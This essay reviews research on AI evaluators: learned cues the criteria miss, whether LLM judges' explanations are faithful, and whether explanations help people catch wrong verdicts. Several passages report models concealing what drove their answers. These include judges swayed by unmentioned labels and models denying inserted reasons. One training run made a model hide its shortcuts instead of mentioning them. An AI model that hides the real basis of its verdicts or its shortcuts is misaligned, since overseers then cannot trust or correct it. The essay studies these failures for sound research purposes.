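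Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether people can report what goes on in their minds. Dewey points out in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* that one successful report shows that a mental process is reportable, but it takes many failures under good conditions to make a case that it isn't.

Some criteria fail because the judge lacks the information needed to apply them. In one study, an LLM judge asked whether jokes were cheap or overused answered yes for 99% of them. A judge that reads one joke at a time can't tell which ones people have been repeating for years.

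In another test, a language model that hadn't seen the votes wrote a 60-word description of each Reddit story. A predictor trained on these descriptions instead of the stories recovered 77% of the articulability gap. In a smaller run, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference. So a short, plain description can convey most of what the criteria missed, but nobody managed to write down how to get from the description to the verdict.

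The gap Spangher and colleagues describe is whatever their trained model learned that their criteria missed. They say they haven't shown that this is tacit knowledge, and they support that explanation only by ruling out others.

### Is the unstated part quality or bias?

A trained model also learns cues that have nothing to do with quality. The researchers searched for these in several ways. For example, they checked whether a model could still predict the outcome from scrambled text, and they used a language model to judge whether a cue concerned the work itself or only how somebody had posted it. When they found an irrelevant cue, they deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its estimated effect from the model's score.

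For the Reddit stories, subtracting the effect of 70 such cues lowered the trained model's accuracy from 79.2% to 73.7%, still well above the criteria. But the trained model stayed ahead on only 3 of the 13 tasks where the researchers tried this. The test is harsh on the trained model, because the criteria kept their full score and, if longer stories really are better, subtracting the effect of length also removes some quality. So the other ten results don't settle the question.

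Acceptance at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, is one of the unresolved cases. The trained model's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 65.4%, below the criteria's 66.8%, and the cues alone could reach 69%. Unidiomatic English and a link to the paper's code were among the strongest cues. So the 39% of predictable acceptance that the criteria missed is poor evidence that reviewers have expertise they can't express. The popularity of stories has a similar problem. The time and order of posting predicted upvotes better than the trained model did from the text (82.9% against 79.2%), although most of the model's lead over the criteria remained among stories posted at a similar point in the queue.

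Suppose a conference trained an evaluator on its past decisions. The evaluator might match those decisions better than any checklist, partly because it marks down authors who write English as a second language. If the organisers had to approve a written list of criteria, they would reject that one, and the evaluator would become fairer but match past decisions less well. This is a strong argument for stated criteria. But a rule that only stated criteria may count would also exclude a reviewer's sense that an idea is fresh, if nobody could define freshness well enough for the list.

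### What happens when people have to give reasons

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives the correlations as 0.11 for students who analysed their reasons and 0.55 for those who didn't. In a second experiment, 243 students made choices about college courses, and those who analysed their reasons or evaluated every attribute of every course made choices further from expert opinion.

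Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. A student might write about how chunky a jam is because that is easy to describe, and then rate the jam accordingly. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's argument in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people explain their judgements with plausible theories rather than by observing their own minds. Wilson and Schooler also suggest that evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike, an effect that resembles sharpening in LLM judges.

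The jam study is weaker than its fame suggests. According to the MIT Press Reader, most of the students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have confused or forgotten some of the jams. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five is too small a sample to prove much. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just written. A related claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought, wasn't supported in an experiment with almost 400 participants. That experiment didn't repeat the jam study, but it weakens the case for the general idea that thinking spoils choices. Agreement with experts is also an odd standard for a student's own taste, and Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons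 isn't harmful in itself.

The effect also depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* that explicit reasoning worsened judgements on an intuitive task but improved them on an analytic one. Written reasoning likewise helped AI judges most on maths and code.

Explaining a judgement may do experts less harm. According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), giving reasons doesn't distort their feelings as it does other people's. But experts can still struggle with criteria that somebody else wrote. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. For each task, the researchers had prompted a model to produce work at three levels of quality. The lawyers made some judgements by scoring a document against a detailed rubric, and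 others by choosing the better of two documents. The rankings based on choices correlated closely with the intended order (0.908), while those based on rubrics hardly did (0.150). Choosing also took less than half the time.

The two methods differed much less on individual judgements. On single pairs, the choices matched the intended order 67% of the time and the rubric scores 54%. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the lawyers who chose between documents had no rubric and could see both documents together. Direct comparison may account for much of the advantage. Having lawyers give each document a single overall mark, without a rubric, would help to separate the two effects.

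### When the verdict has to follow from the reasons

An evaluator that computes its verdict from stated reasons can't use anything in the articulability gap. The resulting loss is about one point when predicting which maths answer an asker will accept, and almost 13 points when predicting which story readers will like. For the bus-lane post, the loss should be close to zero, because everything that matters about the six routes is in the transport report and easy to state. The advantage of using stated reasons is that somebody who disputes one can change the verdict.

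An evaluator that adds reasons without changing its verdict keeps the extra accuracy, but those reasons may leave out much of what the verdict rests on. For the Reddit stories, a justification that listed the known criteria would leave up to 43% of the trained model's advantage over random guessing unexplained. The evaluator could show this gap by publishing two scores, one based on the criteria alone and one based on everything it has learned. If a story scored 50 on the criteria and 90 overall, a magazine editor would know that the written reasons didn't account for the high score, and could read the story.

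At a conference, a large gap between the score from written criteria and the trained model's score could mean that the criteria missed a good idea or that the model reacted to the author's grammar. Spangher and colleagues recommend written criteria where the gap is small, and suggest leaving some tasks with large gaps to people. That is reasonable for choosing stories, but the model learned to penalise poor grammar from decisions that people made. Returning the paper to a human reviewer would help only if the reviewer knew to check for the influence of grammar.

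## Do the stated reasons reflect what produced the verdict?

A reviewer who suspected that an evaluator was penalising poor grammar would probably start by reading its written reasons. Those reasons might cite the lack of a clear contribution, even if the score dropped because the paper left out words like "the" and "a". An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the verdict, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Suppose an evaluator has learned to mark down political posts that contain round percentages. The explanation "Misleading, because the 40% figure belongs to one route of six" would be plausible but unfaithful. "Misleading, because 40 is a round number" would be faithful, but any editor would reject it.

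Early research on LLM judges looked mainly at whether their explanations were plausible. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that several studies credited written explanations with making judges more transparent without testing whether the explanations were faithful. Some didn't evaluate the explanations at all, and others checked only whether they were coherent or consistent across runs, which a language model can easily achieve with an invented reason.

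### Adding a cue that should not matter

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing one thing in the judge's input and checking whether the verdict and the explanation change. Suppose an LLM judge compares two answers, A and B, to each of 200 questions.

1. The tester shows it only the questions and answers. It prefers B 100 times.
2. The tester adds a false note to every prompt saying that experts preferred B, and changes nothing else. The judge now prefers B 136 times.
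3. The tester reads the explanations for the verdicts that switched to B and counts how many mention the experts.

If 36 verdicts switched and only two explanations mention the experts, the other 34 are unfaithful. They might say that B is clearer and better organised. That may be true, but B was just as clear before the tester added the note, when the judge preferred A. (A careful tester would also run the judge twice without the note, because some verdicts change by chance.)

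*The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a similar test of GPT-4o. The prompt said that an expert had written one answer and that the other's author was unknown. Swapping these labels shifted verdicts by 18%, compared with 7% when the label said only that a human had written the answer. According to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges hardly ever mentioned such labels in their explanations. Two judges did mention another cue, the date attached to an answer, but swapping the dates still shifted their verdicts by 37% and 32%.

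A judge that goes along with the experts may be acting rationally, since expert opinion is evidence and a person who couldn't choose between two answers might reasonably defer to it. The explanation is unfaithful because it leaves the experts out. If the judge had mentioned them, someone who knew the note was false could have thrown out the verdict.

The test can only find influences somebody thought to try. A judge that ignores notes about experts may still penalise round percentages. The test also reveals little when the verdict stays the same, because the judge may have had good reasons to prefer B all along.

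### Judges that change their verdicts when labels appear

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a larger version of this test on judges of summaries. They call a judge cue-invariant if an irrelevant cue changes neither its verdicts nor its explanations. For verdicts, this means

P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts).

Cue invariance and faithfulness are different properties. A judge that chooses B because experts preferred it, and says so, is not cue-invariant, but its explanation is faithful. Tapwal and colleagues accept that a cue-invariant judge may still give unfaithful explanations.

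The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges first saw the summaries without labels, then with labels crediting one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program that extracts sentences from the document. In further tests, the researchers swapped the labels, swapped them and then corrected them, or replaced them with impressive but meaningless badges.

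Each judge used three methods. In the baseline method, it gave a verdict with a brief explanation. In the structured method, it had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third method, proof before preference, it had to write notes on each criterion, quoting a passage to support each note, before giving any verdict. It couldn't edit the notes later. It then scored both summaries from the notes alone, and the totals determined the verdict.

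The table shows the verdicts of one judge, Gemma-2-9B, on 1,000 pairs. "First" is the summary that the labels credited to a language model.

| Method | Without labels (first / second / tie) | With labels (first / second / tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| Structured | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 |
| Proof before preference | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 |

The baseline judge split its choices almost evenly without the labels, but chose the first summary every time once it saw them. The labels shifted the structured judge's verdicts towards the first summary by 58 percentage points, compared with 46 for the baseline. So asking for reasons under four headings didn't reduce the labels' influence, and may have given the judge more opportunities to find a difference that didn't exist. With proof before preference, the labels had almost no effect.

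Tapwal and colleagues' main measure of this effect is the share of movement in the verdicts that goes in the direction of the label. It is 1 for the baseline Gemma judge, because every verdict that moved went that way. But the measure doesn't depend on how many verdicts moved. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.77 with proof before preference, even though the first summary gained only 10 verdicts in 1,000 and the second gained 3.

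The success of proof before preference also depends heavily on ties. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, but the baseline judges never gave it, even though their prompt allowed it. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly cue-invariant but useless. The results don't show whether the method would resist a false label when one summary was better. The labels also stay visible while the judge writes its notes, so they could affect which passages it quotes.

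It's less clear that the judges were responding to the labels' content. When the researchers swapped the labels, the baseline judges still chose the first summary in 75 to 100% of pairs, which suggests that the presence of labels mattered more than their content. The paper describes this as strong anchoring to the labels in one place and almost no anchoring in another. Yet when the researchers then corrected the labels, the same judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts. With proof before preference, they changed 5 to 22% of them.

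The evidence about the explanations themselves is weaker. In cases where the verdict stayed the same, the researchers counted how often the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the kind of summary the label favoured than to a description of the other kind. The share was below half for every model, at about 43% for Mistral-7B, 25 to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most about 10% for the other three. They also report that explanations given with labels differed from those given without by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). These figures are hard to believe, because unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula.

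A test with padding is more useful in practice because a developer can hide a label from a judge but not a text's length. The researchers added redundant sentences to one summary. This shifted 4 to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary for baseline judges, 9 to 14% for structured judges and at most 2% with proof before preference. The explanations' wording matched the cue in 30 to 55% of baseline cases, 48 to 70% of structured cases and 15 to 26% of cases with proof before preference. Such an explanation might praise the padded summary for its detail. The study gives no confidence intervals and covers only small models, so the ranking of the three methods is more informative than the exact figures.

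### Asking a model why it answered as it did

Reasoning written before a verdict has a better chance of being faithful than a justification written after it, because it can influence the verdict. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of text on three models that reason at length in writing before answering. They asked for lists, chosen so that one item appeared in more than 99% of answers, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out.

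Some of these reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were more plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein, and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own. They used 50 such questions and ran each one 100 times per model with each kind of reason. The table shows the results as percentages.

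| Model | Left the item out: extreme reason | Left the item out: plausible reason | Gave the inserted reason: extreme | Gave the inserted reason: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6 | 56.4 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9 | 92.9 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2 | 86.1 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted sentences changed most answers, so reasoning written before an answer can affect it. But when the researchers asked for an explanation afterwards, the models often gave a different reason, such as wanting to represent a range of scientific fields. One response that did disclose the inserted sentence described an irrational instruction in its private "think" section, so at least some of the models could still read the sentence.

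The paper's headline figure, that models fail to disclose the influence over 90% of the time, applies only to the extreme reasons. Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, so it isn't surprising that the models rarely repeated that reason, although the explanations they gave instead were still unfaithful. The plausible reasons are closer to what an evaluator might write, and models disclosed those about 40% of the time on average. Even that figure may be too low, because the researchers seem to have put the follow-up question to every answer, including those that had named Einstein. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have given the inserted reason in as many as 63% of the cases where it left him out.

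A newsroom that wants to know why an evaluator called a post misleading should therefore keep the reasoning it wrote before the verdict. If an editor asks the next day, the evaluator will write a new explanation, which may give a different reason. Pavlíček and colleagues found that even reasoning written before the verdict can fail to determine it. Such reasoning can also leave out things that influenced the model.

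Training can make such omissions more common. Rewarding a generative reward model only for its choice does nothing to make its reasons faithful, and penalising bad reasons can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

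Researchers are also trying to examine models' internal activity instead of relying on their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic already monitors models using tools that translate this activity into text, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

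### Describing a judge by its rules

Another approach is to work out the rules a judge seems to follow across many cases, then check whether those rules predict its verdicts. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) does this in two stages, with programs called CLoVE and GloVE, for judges that label requests to a chatbot as harmful or harmless.

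CLoVE explains one verdict at a time. A separate language model first suggests concepts that count for and against the verdict. A tool called LIME then varies the words in the request to estimate which ones affected the judge, and another model discards any concept that those words don't support. One judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. According to CLoVE, the judge did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". A developer can see from this explanation that the judge needs an exception for cooking.

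GloVE combines many such explanations into a short set of rules. It groups similar concepts, has a language model propose a common name for each group, and keeps the name that the most concepts in the group imply. For a fact-checker, one rule might be "misleading if the figure covers only part of the evidence, despite an official source". An editor could apply that rule to the next hundred posts and count how often it predicts the verdict. A justification for a single verdict is harder to test because it needn't imply anything about the evaluator's verdict on the next post.

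Gajcin and colleagues found that, across seven collections of requests, the rules gave the same verdict as a judge called Granite Guardian 71% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection, and the same verdict as Llama Guard 57% to 97% of the time. Some of the highest figures came from collections of harmful requests such as HarmBench, where a rule that called everything harmful would also agree with the judge often. Even a close match wouldn't prove that the judge uses the concepts in the rules, because different considerations can lead to the same verdicts.

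They also tested whether the rules help people understand a judge. Eighteen colleagues saw either GloVE's rules or rules from an older method based on individual words, then predicted the judge's verdicts on ten requests. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and the others 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No group predicted the verdicts without rules, so the study can't show whether either kind helped.

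Gajcin and colleagues conclude that people struggled to understand the faithful rules, and that there is a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding. That may be right, but the rules were also incomplete. The ten requests came from XSTest, a collection that includes many harmless questions that sound dangerous. On XSTest, GloVE's rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of requests and Llama Guard on only 60%, so even somebody who applied the rules perfectly would have made many wrong predictions.

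### If the content can be checked, does faithfulness matter?

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if its content can be checked. An editor can confirm from the transport report that the 40% figure belongs to one route of six, even if the evaluator was really reacting to a round number. The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted this kind of checkable support for a verdict.

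The reply works best when the stated facts are enough to settle the verdict. It works less well for close comparisons of quality, which are also where irrelevant cues can influence a judge most. If two summaries are nearly equal, each will have some real strength, so a judge swayed by the label can still give a true reason for its choice, and an editor who checked that reason would find nothing wrong with it.

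True reasons can also hide unequal treatment. If an evaluator examines one party's posts more strictly than the other's, but flags only posts that leave something out, every justification will prove true when checked. Only comparing its verdicts on both parties' posts, the kind of test Krishnan proposed, could reveal the difference.

The reply also assumes that somebody can do the checking. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a particular checker, either a person or another model, can detect what it is looking for more accurately than a simple baseline.

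In the first case study, language models analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found some evidence that the written reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-14B, reflected its internal computation, though not enough to establish that it did. When they suppressed an activity pattern associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen patterns.

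A jury of three AI judges could not reliably tell which analyses were right, even though it saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It chose the right label for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while labelling them all correct would have been right for 53%. Across all three models in the study, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect.

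In one of these, DeepSeek-14B said that a special character inside the text could make a program measure the text as shorter than it was and reserve too little memory. But the instructions that copy the text stop at that same character, so nothing overflows. All three judges accepted the analysis, even though its content was checkable in principle, while two people who reviewed it independently rejected it. Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better.

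In the second case study, a checker succeeded without relying on faithful reasoning. The researchers gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions with a note saying that an expert, such as a Stanford professor, endorsed one of the wrong options. The model chose that option 112 times. The checker, another model, then examined 22 selected cases and identified every one in which the note had changed the answer. But the checker had the correct answers, and a simple rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well.

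In a selected set of these cases, 73% of the written reasoning mentioned the expert, far more than the judges' explanations in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, possibly because the reasoning came before the answer. But a mention doesn't show how much the expert's opinion affected the answer, and seven attempts to trace its effect to a particular place inside the model failed. Li and colleagues therefore say that a university could use the checker to flag answers like these, but shouldn't show students the written reasoning as an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

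The same applies to the bus-lane post. Once an editor has confirmed that the 40% figure covers one of six routes, the newsroom can publish that as its reason for calling the post misleading, but it can't tell the councillor that this is why the evaluator flagged her post.

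## Do explanations help people notice wrong verdicts?

An editor can confirm the evaluator's reason for calling the bus-lane post misleading by opening the transport report, but an editor with two hundred posts to review may just read the reason, find it sensible and move on. In many experiments, people who saw an explanation agreed with the AI more often than people who didn't, even when the AI was wrong. Whether this extra agreement helps or hurts them depends largely on how often the AI is right.

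### The arithmetic of agreeing more often

When the only possible verdicts are "true" and "false", rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right answer. If a is the evaluator's accuracy, then

final accuracy = a × (share of right verdicts accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong verdicts rejected).

Suppose people who see only the verdicts accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If they accept 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones when they also see explanations, the share of wrong verdicts they reject falls from 50% to 15%.

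| Evaluator's accuracy | Final accuracy without explanations | Final accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 87% |
| 70% | 71% | 71% |
| 60% | 68% | 63% |

The explanations raise people's accuracy by 15 percentage points when the verdict is right and lower it by 35 when the verdict is wrong. They therefore raise overall accuracy only if the evaluator is right more than 70% of the time (0.15a > 0.35(1 − a), where a is the share of verdicts that are right).

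Even with the 90% evaluator, these explanations didn't help people notice mistakes. People accepted right verdicts 30 points more often than wrong ones without explanations, but only 10 points more often with them. Accuracy rose only because people agreed more often with an evaluator that was usually right. Accepting every verdict without reading anything would have given them 90% accuracy. To show whether explanations help people catch errors, a study therefore has to report how often people accepted right verdicts and how often they accepted wrong ones, not just their final accuracy.

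When there are more than two labels, noticing that a verdict is wrong isn't enough to identify the right one. Someone who rejects "supported" on an AVeriTeC claim still has to choose among three other labels.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI's answer is only that the maze has a way out, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the good answers quickly and spend their time on the mazes where the AI failed.

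The path works like a certificate in computer science. Some problems seem to take enormously long to solve, but a proposed solution can be checked quickly. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. A network of 100 points has about 5 × 10^47 possible colourings, but if it has 300 connections, checking a proposed colouring takes at most 300 comparisons.

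Certificates can often prove one answer but not its opposite. If an AI's path through a maze runs into a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. In fact-checking, a quoted sentence can prove that the report gives 40% for a single route, but confirming that it never gives an average for all six routes requires checking the whole report.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the AI must name the nearest, seeing only the path to the exit it chose does little to help people check the answer. Fok and Weld expect that people would do better with the shortest path to each exit, because they could compare the lengths. Similarly, when an LLM judge chooses between two essays, a list of the winner's strengths is of little use unless the reader also knows what the other essay did well.

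Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can verify its answers. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every right answer. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts those answers and solves the rest unaided, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. In the arithmetic above, a far better AI made people less accurate because its explanations led them to agree without helping them tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

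To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments and checked whether people working with an AI had outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. In 24 cases, they judged that the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer. Usually it showed which features had influenced the AI, such as particular words in a hotel review or a defendant's age. The team failed to outperform both in 21 of those cases. It succeeded in the other three, but it also succeeded when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation did allow verification, the team succeeded.

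This pattern is suspiciously tidy. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and some of their decisions are debatable. Two of the experiments gave people an AI's written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts. Fok and Weld counted the arguments as verifiable in the experiment that succeeded, where people could interact with the AI, but not in the one that failed. There may be a good reason for the distinction, but a stricter test would have outsiders classify the explanations without knowing the results.

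The theory does explain why the same kind of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights where a trusted encyclopedia says so, a reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reviewer may still go on to call the film terrible. The bus-lane verdict is closer to the Einstein case, and a verdict that one short story is better than another is closer to the film review.

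Fok and Weld also think that researchers blame people too readily for overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether people defer when the AI is likely to do better. That is fairer to the person, but a newsroom also needs to know how many wrong verdicts people accept.

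### Is it worth the effort to check?

An explanation that lets people verify a verdict helps only if they use it to verify. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat verifying as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. Earlier researchers had often blamed overreliance on cognitive biases, such as sticking to the first answer seen. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one, people judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients. To check the answer, people had to estimate the nutritional content of each ingredient and add up the results.

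In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that told them which exit each maze led to. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when given an explanation, because checking it was much less work than solving the maze. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to read and when a correct answer earned more money.

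Mazes are an unusually favorable test of the theory because anyone can check a drawn path. The experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but few justifications for real verdicts are as easy to check as a path through a maze.

The cost-benefit account also implies that even a quick check can stop being worthwhile as an evaluator improves. Suppose an editor's time costs £24 an hour and publishing a wrong verdict costs the newsroom £5. If the evaluator is wrong one time in five, checking a verdict saves £1 on average. Reading the whole transport report takes ten minutes and costs £4, so the editor skips it. If the evaluator quotes the key passage, the check takes one minute and costs 40p, so it is worth doing. But if the evaluator improves until it is wrong one time in fifty, a check saves only 10p on average, which is less than the one-minute check costs. People who stop checking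 a very accurate evaluator, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have done, may be making a reasonable choice each time, although the remaining errors then reach readers.

### Explanations or evidence?

Fact-checking is a good test of the theory, because an evaluator can show people its argument, its sources or both. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, which others had based on Wikipedia and written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, the passages together with the verdict and explanation, or two ChatGPT arguments, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. The table shows the percentage of claims that people judged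 correctly when ChatGPT's own verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read passages (74% against 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. They did well when ChatGPT was right but accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. On those claims, they would have done better with no help.

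People were 8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations beat passages overall if the model is right more than about 70% of the time (19 / 27), and ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, they would be 84% accurate with explanations and 78% with passages. The higher accuracy wouldn't mean they had become better at catching mistakes, and they would still do worse than the model alone.

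People who resisted a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and his body was taken to New York for burial. ChatGPT called this false, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A model that contradicted itself less often would give readers fewer such clues.

Showing people arguments for both sides of a claim, instead of a single explanation from ChatGPT, reduced overreliance. The share of claims they judged correctly rose from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. A language model can argue well for a false claim. When asked to support the claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, ChatGPT asserted that he did, although he ranked fifth.

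Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly help either. People who saw both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they probably read some of the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they judged only 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. Each group had only 16 people, so the difference could be chance, but reading a confident answer first may affect how people read the evidence.

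In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe an AI fact-checker they built at Google DeepMind. It searched the web and rated 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot. It was right about 87.7% of them, while a majority vote of human raters was right about 80.6%. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by how often its ratings agreed when it rated the same sentence up to 50 times. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time, so the researchers gave those sentences to people and kept the AI's ratings for the rest.

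They then tried ten kinds of AI help for the human raters. Showing the AI's label, explanation and confidence made the raters rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Anything that makes people agree with the AI more often is risky on sentences where it is right only 60% of the time.

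As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them hardest towards an answer made them less accurate. A platform that tested explanations on newcomers could therefore choose the wrong kind for experienced staff.

Evidence can also make people too sceptical. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared giving people written explanations or retrieved passages with giving them only the source PDF. People checked answers faster with either one and were no less accurate. Explanations made people trust and rely on the AI more, while passages made them rely on it less and tend to reject correct answers.

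### Crowdworkers and journalists

Written explanations looked more useful in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged eight news items before and after seeing the rating of a simulated AI system, which was right about six of them. The crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the AI's 75%. The journalists' accuracy rose only from 88% to 89%.

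One group saw only the AI's rating. A second group also saw highlighted claims, highlighted emotional language and a score for how hard the article was to read, and a third saw a written explanation instead. The crowdworkers gained most from written explanations, and those who saw them no longer scored significantly lower than the journalists. But only ten journalists saw that version, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

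The content of the explanations probably matters. People wrote them using professional fact-checks, so they could include facts that weren't in the news item. The highlights only marked words readers could already see. The result may show that telling people relevant facts helps, which isn't quite the same as explaining a verdict.

Schmitt and colleagues also warn that explanations can lead crowdworkers to trust the AI blindly, but their evidence for this is weaker. Journalists and crowdworkers both agreed with the AI less on the two items it had rated wrongly, and journalists agreed less than crowdworkers did. But this comparison doesn't separate people who saw explanations from those who didn't. People who saw explanations did report more trust in the system.

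*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less favorable conclusion than the earlier paper: explanations feel useful and clear but don't consistently improve performance. The number of crowdworkers and several test results match in the two papers, so they almost certainly describe the same experiment and aren't independent evidence. The later paper also reports that accuracy varied more among people who saw written explanations. People evidently want explanations, since 20% of those who saw none asked for one, compared with 8% to 10% of the others.

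### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, who had earlier interviewed fact-checkers about what they need from AI tools, asked 208 people to imagine they were about to publish fact-checks. Participants saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which were wrong verdicts, and how certain the AI was of each. They could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

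One group saw an explanation of the verdict. A second saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, for instance because the documents disagreed. A third saw only the verdict and the percentage, restated in a sentence. The table gives percentages.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76 | 39 | 57 |
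| Of the uncertainty | 71 | 32 | 55 |
| None | 73 | 36 | 83 |

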